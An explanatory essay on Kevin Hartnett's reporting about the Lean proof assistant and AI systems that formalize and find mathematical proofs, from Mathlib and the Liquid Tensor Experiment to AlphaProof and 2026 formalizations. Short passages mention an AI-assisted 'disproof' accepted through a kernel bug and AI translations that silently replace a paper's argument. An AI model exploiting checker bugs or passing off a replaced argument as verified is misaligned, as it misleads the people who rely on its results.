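# What Kevin Hartnett's journalism implies about AI's progress toward doing mathematics

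## Hartnett's reporting and the software it describes

Kevin Hartnett is a journalist who writes about mathematics and technology. He was the senior writer on mathematics and computer science at Quanta Magazine, an online science publication, and still contributes to it. From 2013 to 2016 he wrote "Brainiac," a weekly column for The Boston Globe. His work appears in several volumes of *The Best Writing on Mathematics*, a Princeton University Press series, according to the publisher of his book *The Proof in the Code*.

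Most of Hartnett's articles are not about computers that do mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Kevin Hartnett* page lists recent ones on quantum chemistry and on a teenager who disproved a 40-year-old conjecture. But since 2015 he has repeatedly covered the effort to write mathematical proofs in a form that a computer can check. In that reporting, he asked mathematicians what they thought computers could do for them and published their answers. AI systems have since begun to prove hard theorems themselves, so those answers are now a record of what people close to the subject expected and when.

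Six articles and the book matter here. All the articles appeared in Quanta.

- May 2015: *Will Computers Redefine the Roots of Math?* is about Vladimir Voevodsky, a winner of the Fields Medal (the best-known prize in mathematics), who found an error in his own published work and set out to rebuild the foundations of the subject so that computers could check proofs.
- September 2020: *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* is about researchers who wanted an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for pre-university students.
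- October 2020: *Building the Mathematical Library of the Future* is about mathematicians who were translating textbook mathematics into code for a program named Lean.
- July 2021: *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* is about a team that used Lean to check a difficult proof by Peter Scholze, who had found the proof himself and was not certain of it.
- 8 June 2026: *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, an excerpt from the book, is about the mathematician Terence Tao's experiments with Lean and large collaborations.
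- 9 June 2026: *The Proof in the Code* is a 288-page history of Lean and the people who promoted it.
- July 2026: *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* is a profile of Jacob Tsimerman, a new Fields medalist who thinks AI has put his field in jeopardy.

Hartnett also wrote *Cryptography That Is Provably Secure* in April 2019, about encryption code that carries the same sort of guarantee as a mathematical proof. Lean originated in that kind of work, not in mathematics.

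### Lean and its library

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a computer language, with every logical step stated. Such a proof is called a formal proof, and translating ordinary mathematics into such a language is called formalization. Automath, the first proof assistant, came out in the 1960s, and Coq, the one Voevodsky used, came out in 1989. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013 as a tool for checking software. Mathematicians began using it too, and they sent de Moura so many requests that he suggested they keep their own code repository. They started one in 2017 and named it Mathlib.

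Mathlib is a shared library of definitions and theorems that people have already formalized, and Lean is close to useless for mathematics without it. A formal proof has to trace everything back to something in the library, even facts that an ordinary paper would skip because its readers know them. Hartnett reports that when Tao first tried Lean in 2023, he had to hunt for a library theorem to justify saying that three numbers, each greater than 1, add up to at least 3.

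In early October 2020 Mathlib held 18,416 definitions and 38,315 theorems, which covered roughly the first two years of an undergraduate degree. It had almost nothing on complex analysis or differential equations, and it lacked the definitions needed even to state any of the famously hard Millennium Prize problems. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* has since listed 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems, nearly six times as many of each.

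Adding to the library takes judgment. Sébastien Gouëzel of the University of Rennes worked for a year on a 1,600-line definition of "smooth manifold", a kind of space used throughout geometry. He told Hartnett that for complicated objects "there are maybe 10 or 20 different ways to formalize it." A definition has to be general enough to cover the cases mathematicians care about, but not so general that it is hard to use.

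### A proof in Lean, step by step

A small worked example in the October 2020 article best shows what the mathematician does and what the software does. In July 2020, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot organized an online workshop, *Lean for the Curious Mathematician 2020*. In the opening session, Scott Morrison (now Kim Morrison), then at the University of Sydney, took 20 minutes to prove in Lean that there are infinitely many primes.

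Euclid proved more than 2,000 years ago that no finite list contains all the primes. Multiplying together the primes on any finite list and adding 1 gives a new number. Dividing that number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so no prime on the list divides it. But every whole number above 1 has at least one prime divisor, so the new number must have a prime divisor that is missing from the list.

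The new number need not be prime. The University of York's *Euclid's proof that there are an infinite number of primes* gives the standard example, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031, which equals 59 × 509. The proof still works because both factors are primes that were not on the list.

Morrison began by typing the claim in Lean's language, as the statement that for every whole number *N* there is a prime *p* that is at least *N*. Because *N* can be as large as you like, this means the primes never run out.

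Morrison then had to supply the idea for the proof, a slight variant of Euclid's that uses *N*! (the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *N*) in place of the product of a list of primes. Set *M* = *N*! + 1, and let *p* be the smallest factor of *M* greater than 1. For example, if *N* = 5, then *M* is 121 and *p* is 11. This takes two short lines of code. The theorem's statement doesn't mention factorials or smallest factors, but once somebody has thought of using them, the rest of the proof follows almost automatically.

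Morrison then spent a few minutes breaking the remaining work into pieces small enough for Lean to help with. There were two things to show.

1. *p* is prime. The smallest factor above 1 of any number other than 1 is always prime, and Mathlib has a theorem to that effect. It remains to check that *M* is not 1, which holds because *N*! is greater than 0.
2. *p* is at least *N*. Suppose it were smaller. Then *p* would be one of the numbers multiplied together to make *N*!, so it would divide *N*!. It also divides *N*! + 1, by the way Morrison chose it. A number that divides both must divide their difference, which is 1, and no prime divides 1.

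"It's at this point that you hope Lean takes over," Morrison told Hartnett. Lean does this with tactics, short automated procedures that each do one routine job. One of them, "library search", looks through Mathlib for theorems that might close the current gap, such as the fact that no prime divides 1. Another, "linarith", deals with simple inequalities. In Hartnett's example, if *a* is 2 and *b* is greater than *a*, then 3*a* + 4*b* is greater than 12. In Morrison's proof, linarith handles the step from "*N*! is greater than 0" to "*M* is not 1". When no tactic worked, Morrison filled in the details by hand.

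Lean checked each step of the work against its logical rules, and at the end it certified the whole proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, one of Lean's best-known promoters, compared the step-by-step checking to playing sudoku in an app that buzzes at every illegal move.

The finished code is about twenty lines long. By May 2021 the script from the workshop had already stopped working, partly because Mathlib had renamed the factorial function. Morrison posted a working version after Rukhin (2021) asked a question in the Lean forum thread *Lean for the Curious Mathematician YouTube Examples*.

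### Verification and discovery

Verification means establishing that a given proof is correct. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel does this. Every tactic has to output a complete low-level proof, which the kernel checks. According to Lean's reference manual, bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten the soundness of the system. A bad tactic can waste time, but it can't make Lean accept a false theorem as long as the kernel is sound.

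The guarantee is strong, but it covers only whether a theorem has a valid proof. Lean's manual treats what the theorem's statement means as a separate question, which the kernel doesn't settle. If Morrison had left out the requirement that *p* be at least *N*, the claim would have been only that for every *N* there is some prime. Lean would have accepted the number 2 every time, and the theorem would not have established that there are infinitely many primes. Somebody has to read the statement and confirm that it matches what the mathematician meant.

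A smaller trap is that Lean's editor puts blue check marks beside a finished theorem even when an earlier result it relies on still has a gap, so careful users have Lean list every assumption behind the theorem. Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends writing the statement separately in a trusted setting and running the proof through an independent checker.

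Verification also does not show whether a result is worth having. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that Lean will certify even that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

Discovery means finding a proof, a counterexample or a conjecture that nobody had supplied. In the primes example the discovery is the number *N*! + 1, which Hartnett credited to the human in his 2020 reporting. "You're responsible for the first suggestion," Morrison said. Hartnett himself wrote that Lean could not come up with a proof's overall strategy. Ten days earlier, in his Olympiad article for Quanta Magazine, he had used Euclid's proof to make the same point, with a blunter quotation from Buzzard, "You cannot get computers to get that idea," to which Hartnett added, "At least, not yet."

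The division of work between user and machine is less sharp than the quotations suggest. When linarith closes a gap, it finds a short argument that the user never wrote, so even in 2020 the machine did a small and growing share of the finding. Amelia Livingston, an undergraduate learning Lean, told Hartnett that two years earlier users had to apply the associative law by hand, until someone wrote a tactic for it. One could see Euclid's idea as a much wider gap of the same kind, or as something different altogether. Hartnett leaned toward the second view when he described Euclid's opening move as "an act of art."

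Lean is not an AI system, so a remark about what Lean could not do in 2020 doesn't apply to what other programs might do with Lean's help. Science News' *The Proof in the Code traces efforts to digitally verify mathematical truths*, a review of the book, makes this distinction. Its reviewer writes that proof assistants can't come up with new proofs, and credits them with the success of separate AI programs that can. Those programs propose formal proofs, which Lean accepts or rejects. The 2020 description of Lean can therefore stay true even if the division of labor between people and computers changes completely.

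### Journalism as evidence

Hartnett's articles contain what particular people told him, as he selected and edited it, rather than measurements. They are especially useful because they are dated. A quotation printed in 2020 records what a mathematician said then about what seemed possible, while their memory of it could have changed by 2026.

The October 2020 article's sources are one-sided. All ten people it quotes used proof assistants, built them, or worked on AI that would, and no outsider explains why most mathematicians were not interested. Hartnett includes critics elsewhere. In 2015 he included Michael Harris of Columbia University, who doubted that the drive to mechanize proof "strongly motivate[s] most mathematicians", and in the 2026 excerpt he quotes John Baez calling one of Tao's projects "a colossal waste of time." Lean users are likely to be too hopeful about Lean, so their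 caution is more informative than their enthusiasm. Heather Macbeth, then at Fordham University, guessed that Lean would take decades to become a research tool.

A second reason for care is that the Simons Foundation, which supports research in mathematics and basic science, funds both Hartnett's publishers and the software he describes. The foundation launched Quanta and pays for it, and it runs Quanta Books, which published his book, in partnership with Farrar, Straus and Giroux. Its international arm gave $5 million to the nonprofit that has developed Lean since 2023, and in June 2025 the foundation hosted a two-week Lean workshop that Macbeth helped to lead. Quanta Magazine's *About Quanta* states that the magazine is editorially independent, checks its facts and has no part in the foundation's grants. The 2020 and 2021 articles also predate the nonprofit. These ties give no reason to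 doubt the quotations, but they give some reason to discount the superlatives around the book, such as Hartnett's remark, in the Simons Foundation's *Quanta Books Releases The Proof in the Code*, that Lean was "arguably the biggest shift" in how mathematicians have ever worked.

That remark is about Lean, and the book is mainly a history of verification. Hartnett returned to the subject in late 2023, when he judged that Lean was more than a passing experiment. According to Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project*, an account of an interview with him, the book stops just before it became clear how fast AI could produce mathematics, and he says the story has changed twice since he handed in the manuscript.

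## Checking known proofs: the forecasts and what happened

In October 2020 even Lean's users expected it to be a very long time before Lean was used in mathematical research. Mathlib still covered mathematics only up to about second-year undergraduate level. "It will likely be decades before this is a research tool," Macbeth told Quanta Magazine. Hartnett himself wrote that Mathlib would probably need decades to acquire the content of a research library, and that it would be "a long time" before Lean was a real part of research. Lean's users were almost certain, though, that within a few years they could at least state in Lean the questions on a final-year undergraduate exam.

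In 2019 Buzzard, Massot and Commelin wrote a Lean definition of a perfectoid space, an object from the work that had won Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn the Fields Medal a year earlier. The definition combined more than 3,000 others. They could do very little with it because Mathlib still lacked most of the mathematics in which perfectoid spaces come up. Buzzard called the exercise a "gimmick".

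### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

About a month after Hartnett's article appeared, Scholze asked Buzzard whether Lean could check a proof he was not sure of. The proof belongs to condensed mathematics, Scholze and Dustin Clausen's project to replace topological spaces, the standard setting for ideas such as continuity, with more flexible objects called condensed sets. Scholze's theorem shows that real functional analysis still works after the replacement.

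Scholze had found the proof in one week of July 2019, almost entirely in his head. He finished it on the Friday, despite a hangover, because he had no time to work that weekend and doubted he could rebuild the argument afterwards. The main worry was that the proof has many quantities that depend on one another. He told Hartnett that when he changed one, it was hard to tell how far the others would shift. Breaking Math has since written that Scholze did not doubt the proof, but slides from Lean (2026) quote him as having "some small lingering doubts", which fits Hartnett's account.

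Commelin, then at the University of Freiburg, took on the job. He thought it might take a year or more, and he feared that other mathematicians would not care about the result because Scholze had already proved the theorem. So he asked Scholze to vouch for the project publicly. On 5 December 2020 Scholze wrote on Buzzard's blog that the theorem might be his most important to date, and added, "Better be sure it's correct."

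Commelin first wrote the theorem's statement in Lean, so that everyone was working to prove the same statement. He then split the proof into lemmas, intermediate results that people can prove separately, and posted them on the Lean community's discussion board. About a dozen mathematicians picked lemmas close to their own fields. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student at Cambridge, spent a week on one of them. Scholze answered questions throughout. Once Lean had verified the proof of a lemma, the other mathematicians could rely on the lemma without rereading its proof.

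On 29 May 2021, eight months after Macbeth had spoken of decades, Commelin finished the part of the proof that Scholze had doubted most, and Lean accepted it. In his July 2021 article for Quanta Magazine, Hartnett wrote that a proof assistant had "at last" made a real contribution to the leading edge of research, in effect reversing his own forecast. He also wrote that Lean had verified Scholze's work as "100% correct", which was slightly too strong because the May check covered one part of the proof and the team completed the rest later. Scholze told him "There's no real obstruction" and said the experiment had drastically changed his view of proof assistants.

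Commelin's team had shown that Lean could handle current research, but checking one part of one theorem had taken a dozen experts almost six months, even with the theorem's author on hand to help. It was still unclear whether ordinary mathematicians would ever find Lean worth the trouble.

### A new theorem in three weeks

In November 2014, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, sat on a panel with four other winners of the Breakthrough Prize in Mathematics. He said, without saying when, that mathematicians might one day work in groups of hundreds, with computers instead of human referees checking the results. They would write papers in a language that "some smart software" would convert into a formal one, and the computer would report an error whenever it could not verify a step. Hartnett writes that the moderator and the other laureates found this so preposterous that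 the idea of living in a simulation, which they had also discussed, seemed reasonable by comparison.

In late 2023 Tao tried a version of it. He had just taught himself Lean on a ten-page proof, which took nearly a month instead of the week he had expected. On 9 November he and three co-authors, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners, posted a proof of the polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa conjecture. The conjecture is about the sums of pairs of numbers from a set. Ten numbers form 45 pairs, so ten random numbers usually give about 45 different sums. The numbers from 1 to 10 give only 17, because many of the sums coincide (1 + 6, 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 are all 7). Roughly speaking, the conjecture holds that any set with so few sums must have a similarly orderly structure.

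Tao opened a chat channel for the formalization on 13 November. Within a day a doctoral student, Yaël Dillies, had set up a plan that divided the proof into 13 sections. Tao broke the proof into lemmas of about five lines each, instead of the twenty lines an ordinary paper might use, so that many people could each do a little. In the first week, volunteers added some probability theory that the proof needed and Mathlib lacked. By 28 November Tao had more volunteers than tasks. Morrison finished one job 46 minutes after Tao posted it. The whole project took three weeks, and Tao wrote little of the code himself.

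Commelin questioned how much anyone could conclude from this. He told Tao that so many people had helped because the project was so prominent. Tao had also picked a proof with fairly simple techniques and definitions that were mostly in Mathlib already. Three weeks was therefore close to the best people could do by hand in 2023, with a suitable theorem and a famous mathematician leading the project.

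### AI systems take over the translation

Autoformalization, the use of AI to translate mathematics into formal proofs, was only hoped for at the start of 2026 and became routine during the year. The clearest example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In 2024 Buzzard started a project to formalize a more modern proof by hand, with £1 million to spend over five years. He had promised his funder only to reduce the theorem to mathematics known in the 1980s. Earlier in 2026 he had seen no AI advance that would help him, though he allowed that some tool might make the job quick within five years (Ornes 2026, *The Great Disruption*, Science News).

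The tool arrived within months. Between 7 and 17 August 2026, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude formalize a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the people involved occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Dozens of copies of Claude worked in parallel. In their first attempts, they lost track of the state of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which, so that each agent can see what to attempt next. Commelin and Tao had given their human volunteers similar maps.

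The agents usually checked whether a statement was true before trying to prove it, which caught several false ones early. They were poor forecasters too. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of an argument by the mathematician Barry Mazur, but they finished it at about 9:40 that evening.

The finished proof has about 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* notes that this is more than five times the size of Mathlib. Claude built on earlier work by people, including Mathlib and 106 files it adapted from Buzzard's project and one other. The proof's main argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upward, and human formalizers had already dealt with the smaller ones. Buzzard ran the checks himself and wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, that we learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from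 the proof, because he was already 99.9% sure that the theorem was right. For him the news was how much an AI system could now formalize in 11 days.

The classification of finite simple groups was a harder test, because far fewer people could vouch for it. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetries, somewhat as primes are of whole numbers. The proof that the known list is complete runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Fifteen people had spent six years formalizing one component, the Feit-Thompson theorem. Han (韩, 2026) reported in *AI写下近百万行代码* ("AI writes nearly a million lines of code") that a team led from Tsinghua University had used AI to formalize that theorem and three more in seven months. Zhou Yuan, a team member, said that formalizing the complete classification was still very far off.

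That report came out on 3 September 2026. On 26 October the company Axiom Math released a formal proof of the whole classification. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. This time the checking did turn up something new, as Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the proof had to depart from the published record. The worst was a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to prove the theorem by another route, as they explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

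### Why the forecasts failed

All the forecasts that the work would take decades rested on the assumption that mathematicians "have to manually input mathematics into the program", as Hartnett put it near the top of his 2020 article. Morrison told him that what Lean could handle was "pretty much just a matter of human beings" having translated the textbooks.

If that had stayed true, decades would have been a sensible guess. A proof written out in full in Lean can be 20 to 100 times as long as the handwritten version, according to Breaking Math. The classification is roughly in line with this, with nearly 2,900 lines of Lean for each published page, or about 70 times the original length if a page holds 40 lines. The comparison is loose because the Lean code also includes background that the papers assume. Christian Szegedy, then an engineer at Google, estimated that "way less than one-thousandth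 of one percent" of mathematics had been formalized by 2020.

Szegedy was also trying to build AI systems that would read textbooks and formalize them automatically. Such systems would later overturn the forecasts in Hartnett's article, but he mentioned them only in passing and none of the forecasts accounted for them. Lean's total has passed 260,000 theorems, according to daily.dev's *In math rigor is vital*, a summary of a Quanta article from March 2026. That works out to about 40,000 new theorems a year since October 2020. Claude proved nearly 30,000 in 11 days. A typical Mathlib theorem is much more useful to other people, but even allowing for a large difference in quality, Claude was far faster.

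Hartnett's forecast about the library itself has held up better. Mathlib now contains a statement of at least one Millennium Prize problem that it lacked in 2020, the Riemann hypothesis, which an AI-assisted proof settled in November 2026. It still lacks the definitions for another, the Hodge conjecture, and a recent attempt to state that one needed more than 10,000 extra lines. A careful library of research mathematics may well take decades to build by hand. The mistake was to think that research use had to wait for it, when AI agents could write whatever was missing as they went along.

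Tao's prediction was the most accurate, and unlike the 2020 forecasts it assumed that software would do the conversion. In November 2026 the mathematician Mitchell Taylor published *Lean for the working mathematician*, which gives instructions that any colleague who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to formally verify a paper. Buzzard hosted it on his blog and wrote in the introduction that he would probably not have believed it in 2024, though he had by then spent years promoting Lean.

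### What a Lean check establishes

AI-written proofs have made the phrase "checked in Lean" much more common and harder to interpret. On 12 November 2026 Buzzard published four questions to ask about any such proof, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists together:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
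4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

A person has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, and this is easy to get wrong. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. An expert would notice that at once. Errors in the statement of the classification would be harder to spot, because it depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, including those of most of the 26 exceptional groups that belong to no infinite family. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's agents managed to prove the theorem with them. That is reasonable evidence, because a wrong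 definition of one of the groups would probably make the list incomplete and the theorem false, but it doesn't give the certainty that people associate with Lean.

OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the code plainly does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that there was Lean code could easily assume so.

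Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory compiling the Fermat proof, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. For the third question, a program called comparator takes a trusted statement and checks that the code proves exactly that. Mathlib already had its own statement of the theorem to compare against, and the Fermat proof passed.

The fourth question stopped being hypothetical in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel. An older version of an independent checker also accepted it, because of a second, unrelated bug (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report.

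Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, supervised by the developer Joachim Breitner, along with a proof that this kernel is consistent, meaning it can never accept a contradiction. de Moura (2026) cautions in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that bugs in the underlying software could still cause trouble, so users should run more than one kernel. So far the danger seems to come from people looking for bugs. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug unless someone asked it to.

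A proof can pass all four tests and still leave the accompanying paper unchecked. An AI system that translates a written argument into Lean can repair or replace the argument, and Lean checks only the translation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that this happened with a result on fluid flow that OpenAI announced in September 2026, where the formal proof does not follow the written one. The theorem is still true, but readers cannot assume that Lean has checked the paper's explanation of why.

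Hartnett's interviewers at Breaking Math, not Hartnett himself, connect the first of Buzzard's questions to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They see the same gap between a specification and what somebody meant in an AI system that follows the letter of an instruction but misses its spirit. The comparison is good, although it is easier to specify what you mean in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line that thousands of people can read and agree on, while hardly anything that people want from an AI system in ordinary life can be written down so exactly.

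### Whether formalization can go too far

Some mathematicians think the rush to formalize is a mistake. The critics in the March 2026 Quanta article worry that a single shared system could make mathematical culture more uniform, favor the subfields that suit it, and gradually change which questions people ask. They also think new standards of rigor have historically worked better when mathematicians adopted them to solve a particular problem than when somebody imposed them from above.

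Seven leading members of the Lean community, including Buzzard, Commelin and Morrison, argue that a lousy formalization of known results is worse than none. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in February 2026, the company Math, Inc. used AI to finish a formalization that a group of mathematicians was already working on, about the densest way to pack spheres in higher dimensions. The group tried to clean up the AI's code, found this more trouble than it was worth, and went back to their own version, still with a lot of help from AI. The paper says that the Fermat code, too, probably has little lasting value. Nobody seriously doubted either theorem, so the point of formalizing them was to produce code that other mathematicians could build on.

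Hartnett has answered a milder form of this doubt. His interviewers asked whether Lean might become like chaos theory, important but ignored by most mathematicians. He replied that AI systems will soon produce more mathematics than people can check by hand, so some kind of formal verification will become necessary, whether or not the tool is Lean.

That is a convincing argument for checking new proofs, and the problems Axiom found in the published classification suggest that checking old proofs can help too. But it doesn't address the concern of Avigad and colleagues, who agree that machines should do the checking but worry about what the machines leave behind. They propose using AI to build a large library to Mathlib's standards. Someone would still have to choose the definitions, and Gouëzel spent a year on a single definition.

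## Finding proofs at the Mathematical Olympiad

On 21 September 2020, the opening day of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Hartnett reported in Quanta Magazine on researchers who wanted Lean to find proofs as well as check them. Their project, the IMO Grand Challenge, aimed to win a gold medal. Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research had founded it, and de Moura and Buzzard were also working on it.

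IMO contestants get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours for each set of three, and each problem is worth seven points. The problems require no advanced mathematics, not even calculus, but many depend on finding one good idea.

Hartnett's example comes from 1987, the year Buzzard won a gold medal. The task is to prove that, for any whole number *n* of 3 or more, there are *n* points in the plane such that the distance between any two is irrational and every three form a true triangle with a rational area. One solution puts the points at (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and so on along the curve *y* = *x*². No straight line meets that curve more than twice, so every three points form a triangle. Their coordinates are whole numbers, so each area is a whole number or half of one. The distance between (*a*, *a*²) and (*b*, *b*²) is |*a* − *b*|√(1 + (*a* + *b*)²), which is irrational because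 1 more than a positive square is never a square. The rest of the proof takes a few minutes once you have thought of the curve, but nothing in the problem suggests using it.

### The IMO Grand Challenge

The plan that Hartnett reported had four steps:

1. Fill the gaps in Mathlib, so that Lean could express every Olympiad problem.
2. Have mathematicians write detailed formal proofs of past problems.
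3. Distil from those proofs the strategies that made them work. Selsam said that the individual logical steps were too specific to one problem to help with the next.
4. Train an AI system to search among the strategies for a combination that solves a new problem, much as programs for chess and Go search among moves.

The team hoped to finish the first step before the 2021 contest, and to have formal proofs of dozens of past problems by then.

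The project's website, IMO Grand Challenge, proposed a preliminary set of rules. The system would receive each problem in Lean and answer with a proof in Lean, so that nobody could argue about the scoring. Lean's kernel would have to be able to check each proof within ten minutes, and there would be no partial credit. The system would have the same four and a half hours per session as the students, but it could use any amount of computing power. It could not use the internet, and its makers would have to release it as open-source software before the contest.

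The rules did not include a contest in ordinary language. In January 2023, Jason Rute recalled on the Lean community's discussion board that Selsam had thought this version so hard that he said he would resign if an AI system succeeded at it.

Hartnett wrote that 2020 might be the last IMO without an AI entrant, though he called the Grand Challenge "a moonshot." De Moura said that if Lean took part that year, "we'd probably get a zero." In the same article, Buzzard said that computers could not get Euclid's idea, and Hartnett added "not yet." But Buzzard also suggested that a computer might reach the brilliant idea by "having thousands and thousands of ideas and rejecting all of them" until it came across the right one.

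### How AlphaProof finds a proof

OpenAI tried a version of this in 2022. Its post *openai solves some formal math olympiad problems* describes a language model that searched for Lean proofs and learned from each one it found. The model solved a range of high-school competition problems, including two adapted from the IMO.

Google DeepMind took the approach much further with AlphaProof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof treats a proof as a one-player game. The position consists of the facts established so far and the goals still open. A move is a piece of Lean code, usually a tactic. Lean rejects the move if it is invalid, and otherwise returns the new position. The game ends when no goals remain.

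A neural network takes the current position, suggests moves, and estimates how many steps the proof still needs. One move in the paper's illustration is to let *p* be the smallest factor of *n*! + 1, the step Morrison had to supply by hand in 2020. In Lean, this step is one short line that a program can propose, try out and abandon like any other, which makes Euclid's idea look less mysterious. The example isn't evidence of originality, because the idea is in many textbooks.

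The search then has to decide which move to explore next. Leaving out some technical adjustments, it picks the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (*n* + 1).

*Q* is higher when the proof looks closer to completion after the move. *P* is the weight the network gives the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried any move from this position, and *n* is the number of times it has tried this one. The factor *c* controls how much the search explores. Suppose the search has made 100 tries. A move with half the network's weight and 49 of those tries gets a bonus of 0.1*c*, while an untried move with a tenth of the weight gets a bonus of *c*. If a highly weighted move keeps failing, the search therefore turns to moves with less weight.

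Some moves split a goal into several, as when Morrison had to show both that *p* was prime and that it was large enough. AlphaProof has to prove all the parts, so it prioritizes the one that looks hardest.

DeepMind trained the network in four stages:

1. The network learned from about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) of computer code and mathematical writing.
2. It then studied about 300,000 moves from human-written proofs in Mathlib.
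3. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It translated each of them in many ways, which gave about 80 million formal statements without proofs.
4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove those statements, and Lean checked the results. The successful proofs and disproofs became new training data, and the failures were thrown away.

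The last stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with a reward for success. It used as much computing as 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. The translations didn't have to be accurate, because AlphaProof could still learn from a mistranslated problem, including by disproving it if it was false. In a test on 50 IMO problems, Gemini's first attempt at a translation was right only 60% of the time.

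For the hardest problems, AlphaProof went through an extra stage of training. Gemini generated hundreds of thousands of variations on each problem, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible lemmas, and AlphaProof trained on these while it worked on the original. On 258 past IMO problems, excluding geometry, AlphaProof solved 33% with two minutes of one chip's time per problem. With the extra training and an average of 500 chip-days per problem, it solved 58%. Even then, it solved only 20% of the problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

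### Silver in 2024

DeepMind froze the system before the 2024 IMO, and experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. All through the first day, they could not translate one of the combinatorics problems.

Some problems asked contestants to find an answer and prove it. For those, Gemini suggested 500 candidates, and AlphaProof ruled out wrong ones by disproving them. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for a third. Buzzard had imagined something very similar in 2020.

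AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, after two to three days of extra training on each. These included the hardest problem of the contest, which only five students solved. AlphaProof failed to solve either combinatorics problem. Mathlib still lacked much of the geometry needed to state the geometry problem, so a separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, was used to solve it. Gowers and Joseph Myers marked AlphaProof's solutions by the official rules and gave them full marks. Together, the two programs scored 28 points out of 42, which earned a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

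When Wieser (2024) announced the news to Lean users in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, Buzzard replied within minutes, "Can you claim a silver medal if it took you three days". He added that the students would also have solved far more with three days, and then congratulated the team. His objection to calling the result a silver medal is fair, but it matters less for the question he had raised in 2020 of whether a computer could come up with the ideas at all.

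### Gold without a proof assistant

In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold, without using Lean. They wrote proofs in ordinary language, which human judges marked. OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model, while DeepMind used a version of Gemini with further training in mathematics. DeepMind said that its model worked from the official problem descriptions and finished within the students' time limit, so it no longer needed days of computing or experts to translate the problems. Selsam had thought this kind of contest too hard to plan for.

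Two systems that did use Lean also solved five of the six problems. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) reports machine-checked solutions to all five. *Seed-Prover* (ByteDance, 2025) reports four solutions by the deadline and a fifth after it. All four teams failed on the sixth problem.

Perfect scores followed a year later. In July 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that a model from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote, had scored 42. The model was the lightest in its family. Huawei also announced a score of 42, and *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (中华网, 2026) quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming it. Press reports presented each company's result as the first of its kind.

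*MaxProof* (Cheng, 2026) describes a language model from the company MiniMax that searches for proofs and checks them without Lean. It writes many candidate proofs, looks for errors in them, repairs them, and picks a winner by tournament. It scored 35 on the 2025 problems. The search is much like the one Buzzard described, except that the model learned to do the checking itself and, unlike Lean, can make mistakes.

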